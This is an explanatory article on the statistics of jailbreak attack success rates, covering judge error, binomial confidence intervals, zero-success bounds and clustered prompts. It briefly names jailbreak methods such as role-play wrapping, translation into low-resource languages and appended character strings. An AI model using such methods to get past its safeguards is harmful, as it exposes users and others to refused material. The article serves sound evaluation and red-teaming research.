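# Confidence Intervals for Jailbreak Success Rates and the Double Grading They Require

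## What an attack success rate estimates

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past an AI system's safeguards so that the system produces material it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that count as successful. Researchers use it to compare attacks, rank models by safety and check whether a new safeguard has helped. The rate is an estimate because it is based on a limited number of prompts and responses, and because the grader that marks those responses, now usually a program, makes mistakes.

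### From a harmful request to a percentage

A test starts from a set of harmful requests, such as a request for help setting up a phishing website. An attack rewrites each request, for example by wrapping it in a role-play, translating it or appending a string of odd characters. The target model answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge marks the answer as a success or a failure of the attack. The attack success rate is the average of these verdicts, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the judge as a function that maps a pair (q, r) to a verdict, where q is the original question and r is the response. The pair leaves out the rewritten prompt, so the verdict depends on whether the response serves the original request.

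Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran this chain on eight open-weight models. They sent each model 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, first as written and then in rewritten form. The results cover eleven attacks. An automated judge built from several language models marked 11.08% of the responses to the plain requests as violations, and 18.65% of the responses under attack. The second figure is the simplest kind of attack success rate, the number of violating responses divided by the number of responses graded. Other studies divide by the number of requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe the common practice of counting a request as broken if the judge marks any response to it as a violation, so readers need to know which denominator a study used.

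The oldest kind of judge is a keyword rule, which counts a response as a success if it contains no stock phrase of refusal. Other kinds include trained classifiers, which learn to recognise successes from labelled examples, and prompted language models, which grade each response according to written instructions. Nguyen and colleagues used one judge of each kind on eight attacks, with 50 requests and three small models. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, in which models have had little safety training. Over its 150 combinations of request and model, the keyword rule counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the prompted language model 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read the 50 responses selected for one of the models, they found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but merely translated the request back into English.

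### The quantity behind the number

An attack success rate describes the results for one set of prompts, one batch of responses and one judge. People who quote it usually want to know how often the attack would work on similar requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% of those on standard care. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the drug also relies on a claim about patients outside the trial, and the 65% is only evidence for that claim. Statisticians call the observed figure the estimate and the quantity it stands for the estimand.

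For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through what they call a probabilistic threat model. It specifies a success criterion s, a distribution D of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If each request gets one response, the estimand is

α = Pr[ s(L(τ(x)), x) = 1 ], with x drawn at random from D.

Here x is a harmful request, τ(x) the rewritten version and L(τ(x)) the target system's response. The criterion s equals 1 when that response really is the undesirable behaviour x asked for. Chouldechova and colleagues call α the attack success probability. Studies don't observe α directly, but replace D with a list of prompts and s with a judge, and either replacement can introduce error.

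The first problem is the criterion for success, because the field has no standard one. Maple and colleagues give this as one reason they could not reproduce some published success rates. Depending on the study, a success may be a response without an explicit refusal, a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. A judge has an error rate only relative to a stated criterion, so, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the 96.0% and the 2.7% for the translation attack do not by themselves show that either judge was wrong. If success means the absence of refusal phrases, the keyword rule is right by definition, but if it means useful help with the request, the responses that only translated are failures that the rule graded wrongly.

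The list of prompts raises a similar problem. In a well-known comparison of jailbreaks, attacks using "harmful" prompts about political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts from that category against the OpenAI usage policy that the comparison had invoked. They found that complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence of how often a model breaks the policy.

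A list of plainly harmful requests may not represent harmful requests in general. Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 prompts and kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve models. Within each kind of harm, they gave priority to prompts that most models had answered safely, kept 75, and had two reviewers choose 24 that were short, clear and easy to rewrite. This is a sensible way to find requests that leave an attack something to overcome. But as they acknowledge, the requests are not a random sample of each kind of harm, so the 18.65% applies to requests chosen this way.

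The conditions include the attacker's knowledge and resources, and the target model's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. They also include the number of attempts per request, since a request is more likely to succeed in hundreds of tries than in one. Two rates obtained under different conditions may estimate different quantities, as if a trial compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask first for conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing, and then for measurement validity, meaning that the prompts and the judge measure those estimands.

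### Sampling error and grader error

In the running example, which is invented, a team sends 2,000 distinct attack prompts to one model and collects one response to each. The judge marks 600 of the responses as successes, so the judged rate, written p, is 600/2,000, or 30%.

The goal is to estimate the true rate, θ, which is the share of responses that a more trusted grading method would mark as successes if it graded all of them. The trusted method is usually a group of trained people, and its verdict on a response is the reference label. *JailbreakBench* (2024), an open benchmark for jailbreak attacks, used the majority vote of three expert annotators as the reference label, and a rule-based judge agreed with that vote only 56.0% of the time. Human labels can also be wrong, so Mu prefers to speak of a judge's agreement with people rather than its correctness. When nine reviewers graded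 the same 40 responses for Maple and colleagues, their reliability on the final verdict was 0.88. A single reviewer then labelled each of the remaining responses in a set of 859. θ therefore approximates α only as well as the reference labels and the choice of prompts allow.

The judged rate of 30% can differ from θ because of two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from chance in which prompts and responses were sampled. With another 2,000 prompts from the same source, or a second response to each of the same prompts, the judge might have marked 583 or 621 successes instead of 600. This error shrinks as the team grades more responses, and grading four times as many halves its typical size.

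Collecting more responses does not reduce grader error. A judge that counts a certain kind of harmless answer as a success will keep doing so however many responses it grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that approves every response. The paper discusses judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the argument also applies to attacks. If a judge marks every response as a success, the judged rate is 100% whatever the true rate is, and more responses will not change it. Real judges make less extreme errors, and the size and direction of the resulting bias depend on their error rates and on θ.

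### What a 95% confidence interval claims

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that expresses its sampling error. For 600 successes in 2,000 responses, a standard formula gives a range from about 28% to 32%. The half-width, the distance from the centre of the interval to either end, is two percentage points.

The 95% describes the method that produced the range. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak results, uses the usual wording, that the interval covers the true proportion with probability 0.95. If a thousand teams each drew their own 2,000 prompts from the same source, used the same model and judge, and applied the same formula, about 950 of their intervals would contain the value they were all estimating. This proportion, over repeated studies, is the method's coverage. If a method labeled 95% has a coverage of only 88%, its users are more confident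 than they should be.

The 95% is therefore not the probability that θ lies between 28% and 32%, because once a team has computed its interval, θ is either inside it or outside it. It also doesn't mean that 95% of later studies would report a rate within that range, since their estimates vary too. The interval applies only to the kinds of request, the temperature and the model version that the team tested.

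For jailbreak rates, the most damaging misreading is about which rate the interval estimates. The range from 28% to 32% is for the rate at which this particular judge labels responses as successes. If the judge and the reference method differ, θ may well lie outside that range, and a larger test then narrows the interval around the wrong value. Maple and colleagues withheld their results for individual models on individual kinds of harm partly because any margin of error would have reflected sampling variation but not the judge's uncertainty. The reporting checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes stating whether an interval represents randomness from the choice of test responses, the choice of responses that people graded, repeated runs of the judge, or some combination.

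### Measures of a judge's accuracy

Each verdict from a yes-or-no judge is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, where "positive" always means that the attack succeeded. Mu compared six published judges with human labels on 330 responses, 73 of which people had marked as successes. One judge used the grading prompt from *JailbreakBench*, run on a language model that Mu also used for four of the others, and agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the responses. Mu's published percentages imply the following counts.

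| | Reference label: success | Reference label: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: success** | 55 true positives | 30 false positives |
| **Judge: failure** | 18 false negatives | 227 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the probability that the judge marks a true success as a success. In the table it is 55 out of 73, or 75%. Specificity is the probability that the judge marks a true failure as a failure, which is 227 out of 257, or 88%. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 12%. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within a single column of the table, so neither depends directly on how many successes and failures the set contains.

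Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of judge-marked successes that are true successes. Here it is 55 out of 85, or 65%, so about one in three of the successes this judge marked was a failure according to the human labels. Precision changes with the true success rate. If the same judge kept its sensitivity and specificity but graded responses of which only 5% were true successes, its precision would drop to about 25%, because failures would be so numerous that they would make up most of the responses it marked as successes.

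Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. For the table, J is 0.75 + 0.88 − 1, or about 0.64. Simple agreement can be high even when J is zero. A judge that marked all 330 responses as failures would have a sensitivity and a J of zero, yet it would agree with the human labels 78% of the time, not far below the 85.5% above.

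Compared with human labels, Maple and colleagues' judge missed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.836, a specificity of 0.621 and a J of about 0.46. They had tuned the judge to miss few violations, which tends to raise the number of false alarms. They attribute the remaining errors to the fact that responses to jailbreak prompts are often encoded or set inside a story, and trained people find them harder to grade too.

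The team cannot calculate any of these measures from the judge's verdicts alone. In the running example, the verdicts would be the same whether all 600 judged successes were real or half were false alarms. The team therefore needs some responses with both a judge verdict and a reference label. These m responses form the dual-graded sample, which Lee and colleagues, like many others, call the calibration set.

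## Confidence intervals when the grader is taken as correct

Suppose for now that the judge makes no mistakes, so that every success it counts is real. Only sampling error is left, and the task is one that statisticians have worked on for about a century, estimating a proportion from a count. A team sends n prompts, each of which succeeds with probability θ, and counts x successes. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the count follows the binomial distribution:

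Pr(X = x) = C(n, x) θˣ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x attempts out of n. With a true rate of 10% and 50 prompts, the most likely count is 5, but the probability of a count from 2 to 9 is about 94%. The team might therefore report a rate as low as 4% or as high as 18%. An interval method works in the opposite direction, from the observed count to the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced it.

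The model requires a clear definition of an attempt. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an attack that adapts over several passes as one trial with a fixed budget rather than a set of independent attacks. Repeated tries at one prompt, or many variants of one request, also break the independence assumption and need wider intervals than those below.

### The normal approximation and its failures

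The textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p = x/n is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% coverage. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes has a roughly normal distribution. Here that distribution is centred on θ, and its standard deviation, called the standard error, is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Since nobody knows θ, the formula uses p in its place.

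For 5 successes in 50 attempts, p is 0.10 and the standard error is √(0.09/50), or 0.042. The interval runs from 0.017 to 0.183.

The trouble comes from using p in place of θ. When a sample contains too few successes, p is too low, and near zero the estimated standard error is too low as well, so the interval is centered too low and is too narrow. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the team had proved that the attack never works. Suppose the true rate is 2% and many teams each try 100 prompts. About 13% of them will see no successes, and their intervals will all miss the true rate, so coverage can't be higher than about 87%. The same problem occurs near 100% when a sample contains too few failures.

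The Wald interval can also include impossible rates. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the lowest violation rate for requests sent without an attack was 1.56%, for violent crimes. That corresponds to 3 violations among the 192 responses that eight models gave to 24 requests. Even if one treats the responses as independent, the interval runs from −0.2% to 3.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position*, a paper on error bars for tests of language models, that the interval crosses zero when p is positive but below 1/(1 + n/z²). For 50 attempts, this happens with one, two or three successes.

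Many textbooks permit the Wald interval when nθ and n(1 − θ), the expected numbers of successes and failures, are both at least 5 or 10. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the interval's exact coverage and found that meeting such conditions doesn't ensure the stated coverage. With 40 attempts and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but a 95% interval has a coverage of only 91.9%. Coverage also changes erratically with the true rate. With 100 attempts, it is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if the rate is 10.7%.

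Their most striking case is a true rate of 0.5%, where coverage is 94.5% with 591 attempts and 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops this sharply because the number of successes must be a whole number. With 591 attempts, a single success gives an interval whose upper end just reaches 0.5%, while with 592 it falls just short. About 15% of samples at this rate contain exactly one success, and with 592 attempts their intervals all miss the true rate. A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this, since coverage climbs back to 94.8% at 953 attempts but drops to 85.2% at 954. Goldstein-Greenwood (2025), in *Poor performance of Wald CIs for proportions*, quotes a statistician who wants all courses to stop recommending the Wald interval but still finds it in quite a few textbooks.

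### The Wilson score interval

Wilson's method, from 1927, avoids the substitution. It tests every possible value of θ with the standard error that this value would itself imply, and keeps θ if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The two ends of the interval are the values that only just pass, so they solve

(p − θ)² = z² θ(1 − θ)/n.

This is a quadratic equation in θ. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (n + z²)θ² − (2np + z²)θ + np² = 0, and the usual formula for a quadratic then gives the interval:

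(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For 5 successes in 50, z² is 3.84, so the centre is (5 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84), or 0.129. The half-width is 0.085, and the interval runs from 0.043 to 0.214. It reaches about twice as far above the observed 0.10 as below it, because a true rate of 20% produces more variable counts than one of 5% and can more easily yield a sample far from the true rate. For the 3 violations in 192 responses, the interval is 0.5% to 4.5%.

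The centre of Wilson's interval is close to the success rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data. Agresti and Coull proposed a separate method that adds these four imaginary results and applies the Wald formula to the new totals. For samples above 40, its interval hardly differs from Wilson's, and Brown and colleagues recommend it mainly because it is easy to remember.

These gains in coverage don't generally require longer intervals. A companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), compares the expected lengths of the Wald interval and four alternatives. The Agresti–Coull interval was always the longest of the alternatives, and the other three were shorter than Wald's except at rates near 0 or 1. There, the Wald interval is short because it leaves out rates it should include.

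Several jailbreak papers from 2026 use the Wilson interval. *The Great Pretender* reports it for all its success rates, each computed from 5,000 runs (1,000 prompts with five random seeds). *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defences on six open-weight models, uses it for every interval it gives for a proportion. *Cortex* specifies it for pooled attack attempts. The first two papers avoid the normal approximation because success rates are often close to 0 or 1.

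*The Great Pretender* slightly overstates the Wilson interval's reliability when it describes the interval as remaining valid for success rates near 0% or 100%. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage drops in a few narrow ranges very close to those ends. With 100 attempts and a true rate just under 0.18%, coverage is about 84%, because about 16% of samples contain at least one success, and a single success puts the lower end of the interval above the true rate. They suggest replacing the lower end for a single success with 0.051/n, where n is the number of attempts, which would give 0.05% here. The correction matters mainly to someone who needs a lower limit on the rate of a very rare event.

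### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end is the value of θ at which x or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which x or fewer would have that probability:

Pr(X ≥ x | θ = lower end) = 0.025 and Pr(X ≤ x | θ = upper end) = 0.025

When x is 0, the lower end is 0, and when x equals n, the upper end is 1. Software computes each end as a percentile of a beta distribution, which is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. The lower end is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

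For 5 successes in 50, this gives 0.033 to 0.218, which extends further than Wilson's interval on both sides. Statisticians call the method exact because its coverage is at least 95% for every possible true rate. Its coverage is often well above 95%, however, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on the guarantee. A developer who has promised to withhold a model if its attack success rate might exceed some limit could have good reason to insist. The extra width has little benefit when describing the result of an ordinary experiment.

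A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what one believes about θ before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues use Beta(1, 1), which spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After x successes in n attempts, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x),

and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the interval. For 5 in 50 the distribution is Beta(6, 46) and the interval is 0.044 to 0.214, almost the same as Wilson's. Brown and colleagues prefer the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. They recommend it alongside the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer.

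Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian interval also lets someone who accepts the prior say that θ lies between 4.4% and 21.4% with probability 95%. With 50 results, the two standard priors give similar answers.

| Method | 5 successes in 50 | 0 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.017 to 0.183 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.043 to 0.214 | 0 to 0.037 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.033 to 0.218 | 0 to 0.036 |
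| Bayesian, even prior | 0.044 to 0.214 | 0.0003 to 0.036 |

### What zero successes allow one to claim

Tests of well-defended models often find no successful attacks. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested without an added defence refused all 100 attack prompts. For zero successes in 100 prompts, the 95% Wald interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval extends from 0 to z²/(n + z²), or 3.7%.

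When all n attempts fail, a simpler upper bound is the true success rate θ at which that outcome would have a 5% probability. The probability of no success in n attempts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so θ is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 100 attempts with no success, it gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 3%. This is lower than Wilson's 3.7% mostly because a one-sided bound puts the whole 5% chance of error above the interval, whereas a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% there.

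Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples above 30. They wanted doctors who had seen no disaster with a new procedure to quote a range from zero to an upper limit rather than assume the procedure was safe. Likewise, a team with no successes in 100 jailbreak attempts can claim that the attack's success rate is probably below about 3% for prompts like the ones it used, on that model and with those settings, but this would not show that the model is immune. If the true rate were 1%, more than a third of such tests would still end with no success. To put the bound at 1%, a team needs about 300 attempts without a success, and for 0.1%, about 3,000.

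In their audit, Pratap and colleagues say the defences they added entirely caused the successes that then appeared on the four resistant models, because those models had refused everything without a defence. One model's rate rose from 0% to 4% under one defence. Chance is a reasonable explanation for that rise, because a constant true rate of 2% would produce no successes in 100 attempts about 13% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the same model's rise from 0% to 11% under a different defence.

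An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule of three to compare options may mix methods and reach incoherent conclusions. If a team lists 3% for a model with no successful attacks in 100 and 2% for a model with two in 100, the model that resisted every attack looks weaker. Reporting the count and the same kind of interval for every model avoids this problem. The paper adds that pessimism builds up when someone combines several rule-of-three bounds.

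Bayesian intervals are less stable when a sample has no successes, because the choice of prior then has a good deal of influence. After 100 failures, the uniform prior gives an upper end of 3.6% and the Jeffreys prior about 2.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) concludes from such conflicts that analysts should use a prior that reflects what they know, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". It also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when it is used in a later calculation.

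Bowyer and colleagues take the opposite view for tests of language models. They prefer a uniform prior, so that the error bars depend on the results and not on what the analyst expected. A uniform prior is the better default for published safety results, because a developer who started out very confident in a model could otherwise report a very low upper bound after few attempts. Analysts with good outside information can still add a second interval, provided they state the prior.

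### A simulation with independent questions

Exact calculations like those of Brown and colleagues show how a method behaves at a particular true rate. Bowyer and colleagues measured how the methods perform across a range of rates, at sample sizes typical of small language-model tests. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 data sets of independent right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes (N = 3, 10, 30 and 100), or 80,000 in total. They computed intervals for every data set and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate, which is called coverage. Coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point across five repetitions with different random seeds.

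At N = 100, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times and takes the spread of the resulting averages, also had lower coverage than stated. It doesn't help when a sample has no successes, because every resample also has none. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sample sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals and supplies a few lines of code for each.

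The setup somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with rates that clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small samples, which is an error on the cautious side, but the excess width shrank quickly as the samples grew. The Wilson interval doesn't use a prior, which makes it the simpler choice for a single success rate.

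The 92.5% is also an average over all true rates, most of them far from 0 and 1. For an attack that succeeds 2% of the time, the normal approximation does considerably worse at the same sample size, as the limit of 87% shows. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands of independent results but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. A team doesn't need to know that size, because the alternatives take no extra work.

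Large tests often contain only a small number of requests of each kind. Maple and colleagues have 24 requests for each kind of harm, so a success rate near 50% for one model, one attack and one kind of harm has a confidence interval with a half-width of about 20 percentage points.

### How many responses a given precision requires

For rates away from 0 and 1, all four methods give a half-width of approximately

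h = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many responses because the sample size n is under the square root. Solving for n gives n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/h², where h is half the interval's width. Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, a team that has no idea what rate to expect can plan for that case.

| Half-width | Responses needed at a rate of 50% | Responses needed at a rate of 10% |
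|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 385 | 139 |
| 0.03 | 1,068 | 385 |
| 0.01 | 9,604 | 3,458 |

The 35 in the top row is only a rough guide, because it implies three or four successes and the approximation is poor with so few.

Lower success rates need fewer responses for the same absolute precision, but their intervals are wider relative to the rate. With 1,000 responses, the half-width is 3.1 percentage points at a rate of 50%, 1.9 points at 10% and 0.6 points at 1%. These half-widths are 6%, 19% and 62% of their respective rates. When successes are rare, the relative half-width is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of successes, and the number of failures barely affects it. Measuring a 50% rate to within a tenth of its value takes 385 responses, while measuring a 1% rate with the same relative precision takes about 38,000. A claim that a safeguard cut the success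 rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore needs far more data than a claim that it cut the rate from 50% to 25%.

All of these calculations assume that the team fixed n in advance. If the team instead keeps adding responses until the interval looks narrow enough, the interval loses its stated coverage. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (Chen and Chen, 2013) identifies this as a fundamental flaw in an earlier published method. The problem is clearest with the Wald interval, which has zero width after a single failed attack, so the team could stop there. Chen and Chen describe stopping rules that adjust for the repeated checks and keep the stated coverage.

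Comparing two attacks takes more data than measuring one. If each attack gets its own n prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

Suppose that the true rates are 30% and 40%, and that the team wants an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference will exclude zero. Statisticians call this chance the power of the study. The true difference must then be 1.96 + 0.842 standard errors, where the 0.842 appears because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. The number of prompts per attack is

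n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)/0.10²,

which is about 354, or 708 in all. With 100 prompts per attack, a common size, the power is only about 32%, so roughly two out of three such studies would fail to detect a real difference of ten points. Sending the same prompts with both attacks can lower the requirement, but calls for a different calculation.

Checking whether the two attacks' separate intervals overlap is an unreliable way to compare them. If the attacks succeed on 60 and 80 of 200 prompts, the intervals around 30% and 40% overlap, but the interval for the difference is 10 plus or minus 9.3 percentage points, which excludes zero.

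In the invented running example, the grader judges 600 of 2,000 responses to be successes. The choice of method barely matters here because the sample is large and the rate is far from 0 and 1. The Wilson interval has a centre of (600 + 1.92)/(2,000 + 3.84), or 0.3004, and a half-width of 0.0201, so it runs from 0.280 to 0.320.

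## Repeated attempts, related prompts and paired comparisons

The intervals described so far require independent responses, which many jailbreak tests don't provide because researchers often try the same prompt several times or write many variants of one request. If an attack works on a prompt once, it is more likely to work on it again, so a second try adds less information than a new prompt would.

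In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count repeats as if they were new prompts. Their Wilson intervals use an n of 5,000 (1,000 prompts times five random seeds), with no adjustment for the repeats. However, they assume in an appendix that each request has its own success probability, which implies that the five results for a request are correlated.

### The design effect

Suppose a team tries each of G prompts k times and collects n = Gk responses, each counted as 1 or 0. The overall success rate is θ, so a single response has variance v = θ(1 − θ). Let ρ be the correlation between two attempts on the same prompt, and suppose different prompts are independent.

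The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. The k attempts on one prompt contribute k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of ρv, so the number of successes on that prompt has variance

kv + k(k − 1)ρv = kv[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Adding this up over G prompts and dividing by n² gives the variance of the success rate:

(v/n) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With n independent responses, the variance would be v/n. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. With five attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. The 5,000 responses are then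 equivalent to about 1,667 independent ones, and the correct interval is √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as one that treats all 5,000 as independent.

The correlation depends on how much prompts differ. If prompt i succeeds with its own probability pᵢ on every try, then

ρ = Var(pᵢ)/[θ(1 − θ)].

When all prompts have the same success probability, ρ is 0 and repeats are as informative as new prompts. ρ is 1 when every prompt either always works or never works, because repeats then add no information. It is about 0.5 if half of the prompts succeed on 15% of tries and the other half on 85%. For 1,000 prompts with five tries each and an overall success rate of 30%, ρ has the following effects.

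| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5,000 | 1.3 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 3,571 | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1,667 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |

More tries per prompt can't make up for a lack of prompts. As k grows, the effective sample size approaches G/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, a list of 1,000 prompts never gives more information than 2,000 independent responses. Ten tries per prompt already give an effective sample size of 1,818. A team that can collect 5,000 responses and only wants the overall rate should therefore use 5,000 different prompts, if it has that many.

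Monteuuis and colleagues don't report a correlation, so readers can't tell how much wider the intervals should be. The number of prompts is also unclear. In explaining the differences between seeds, they mention a 10-prompt evaluation set, and 10 prompts with five seeds give 50 results rather than 5,000. At a success rate of 50%, the Wilson half-width is 1.4 percentage points for 5,000 independent results and 13 for 50.

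### Prompts that share a source

The same formula applies when different prompts share something, such as a template or an underlying request. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and k is then the number of responses in it.

Qiu measured the effect on real evaluations of mathematics and programming, not jailbreaks. In one test, a small language model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants. The correlation between its results on variants of the same template was about 0.74. The standard deviation of the model's score was 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, but 9.2 points when each draw contained 10 variants from each of 10 templates. An interval that treats the problems as independent had nearly the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99%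 in the first case to 51% in the second.

A small correlation also matters if the clusters are large. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and the typical correlation between tasks from the same repository was only 0.037. A sample of 20 tasks from each of two repositories still has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.037, or 1.7, which predicts a standard deviation 1.31 times that of 40 tasks picked at random. Qiu measured a ratio of 1.25.

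These correlations can't simply be applied to attack prompts. Across 129 systems tested on the programming tasks, most values lay between 0.007 and 0.073, so the correlation depends on the system even when the tasks are the same. Jailbreak prompts also often have more in common than programming tasks from the same repository. For example, a hundred requests inserted into the same role-play template may all fail if the model has learned to recognise the template.

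### Averages, clustered errors and resampled prompts

The simplest remedy is to average the results for each prompt first. A thousand prompts with five tries each then give 1,000 numbers, each 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. These numbers are independent if the prompts are, and the standard error of their mean is their standard deviation divided by √1,000. ρ doesn't have to be estimated separately, because the standard deviation of the averages already reflects how much the prompts differ.

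This calculation relies on the normal approximation, so it is less reliable for rates near 0 and 1. A reasonable alternative there is to put the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. In the invented running example, suppose the 2,000 responses with 600 successes had come from 400 prompts with five tries each, and that ρ was 0.5. The effective sample size would be 667 and the Wilson interval would be 26.6% to 33.6%, compared with 28.0% to 32.0% for 2,000 distinct prompts.

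Clustered standard errors do the same job for clusters of unequal size. Evan Miller recommended them for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where, as Bowyer and colleagues recount, the typical case is a reading test with several questions on each passage. The formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (yₐ − ȳ)(y_b − ȳ),

where ȳ is the overall success rate and the sum includes every ordered pair of different responses a and b from the same cluster. If two responses in a cluster are both successes or both failures, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If responses in a cluster agree no more often than chance, the products roughly cancel.

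A team can also use the bootstrap, provided it resamples whole prompts. Each resample then contains 1,000 prompts, drawn with replacement, and all five results for each. Resampling the 5,000 results individually would break up the groups and again make the interval too narrow.

All these methods depend on choosing the right cluster, which is the largest unit that responses share. If a team writes 20 variants of each of 50 requests and tries every variant five times, it has 50 clusters of 100 responses. The shared source is easy to overlook. Qiu at first split the mathematics data by template, to estimate the correlation on one part and check the prediction on the other. Most of the original questions behind the first part were also behind the second, because one question could have templates at up to three levels of difficulty.

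### Why few clusters cause trouble

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when the sample has only a few clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from those few. They also tend to be too low, because the formula measures each cluster's distance from an average that includes that cluster. With a single cluster, the deviations from the average sum to zero, so the clustered standard error is practically zero. Even under favourable conditions, with clusters of equal size whose averages follow a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval that uses the multiplier 1.96 covers the true value about 85% of the time with five clusters, 90% with ten and 94% with thirty.

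Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals in a simulation. For each data set they drew an overall success rate θ at random between 0 and 1, and a number d that controls how similar the clusters are. Each cluster t then got its own success rate from a beta distribution centred on θ:

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

Under this model the correlation within a cluster is 1/(1 + d). They drew d from a gamma distribution with mean 1, which makes the average correlation about 0.6, so the clustering was strong. The data sets had between 3 and 100 results, as in their simulation with independent questions.

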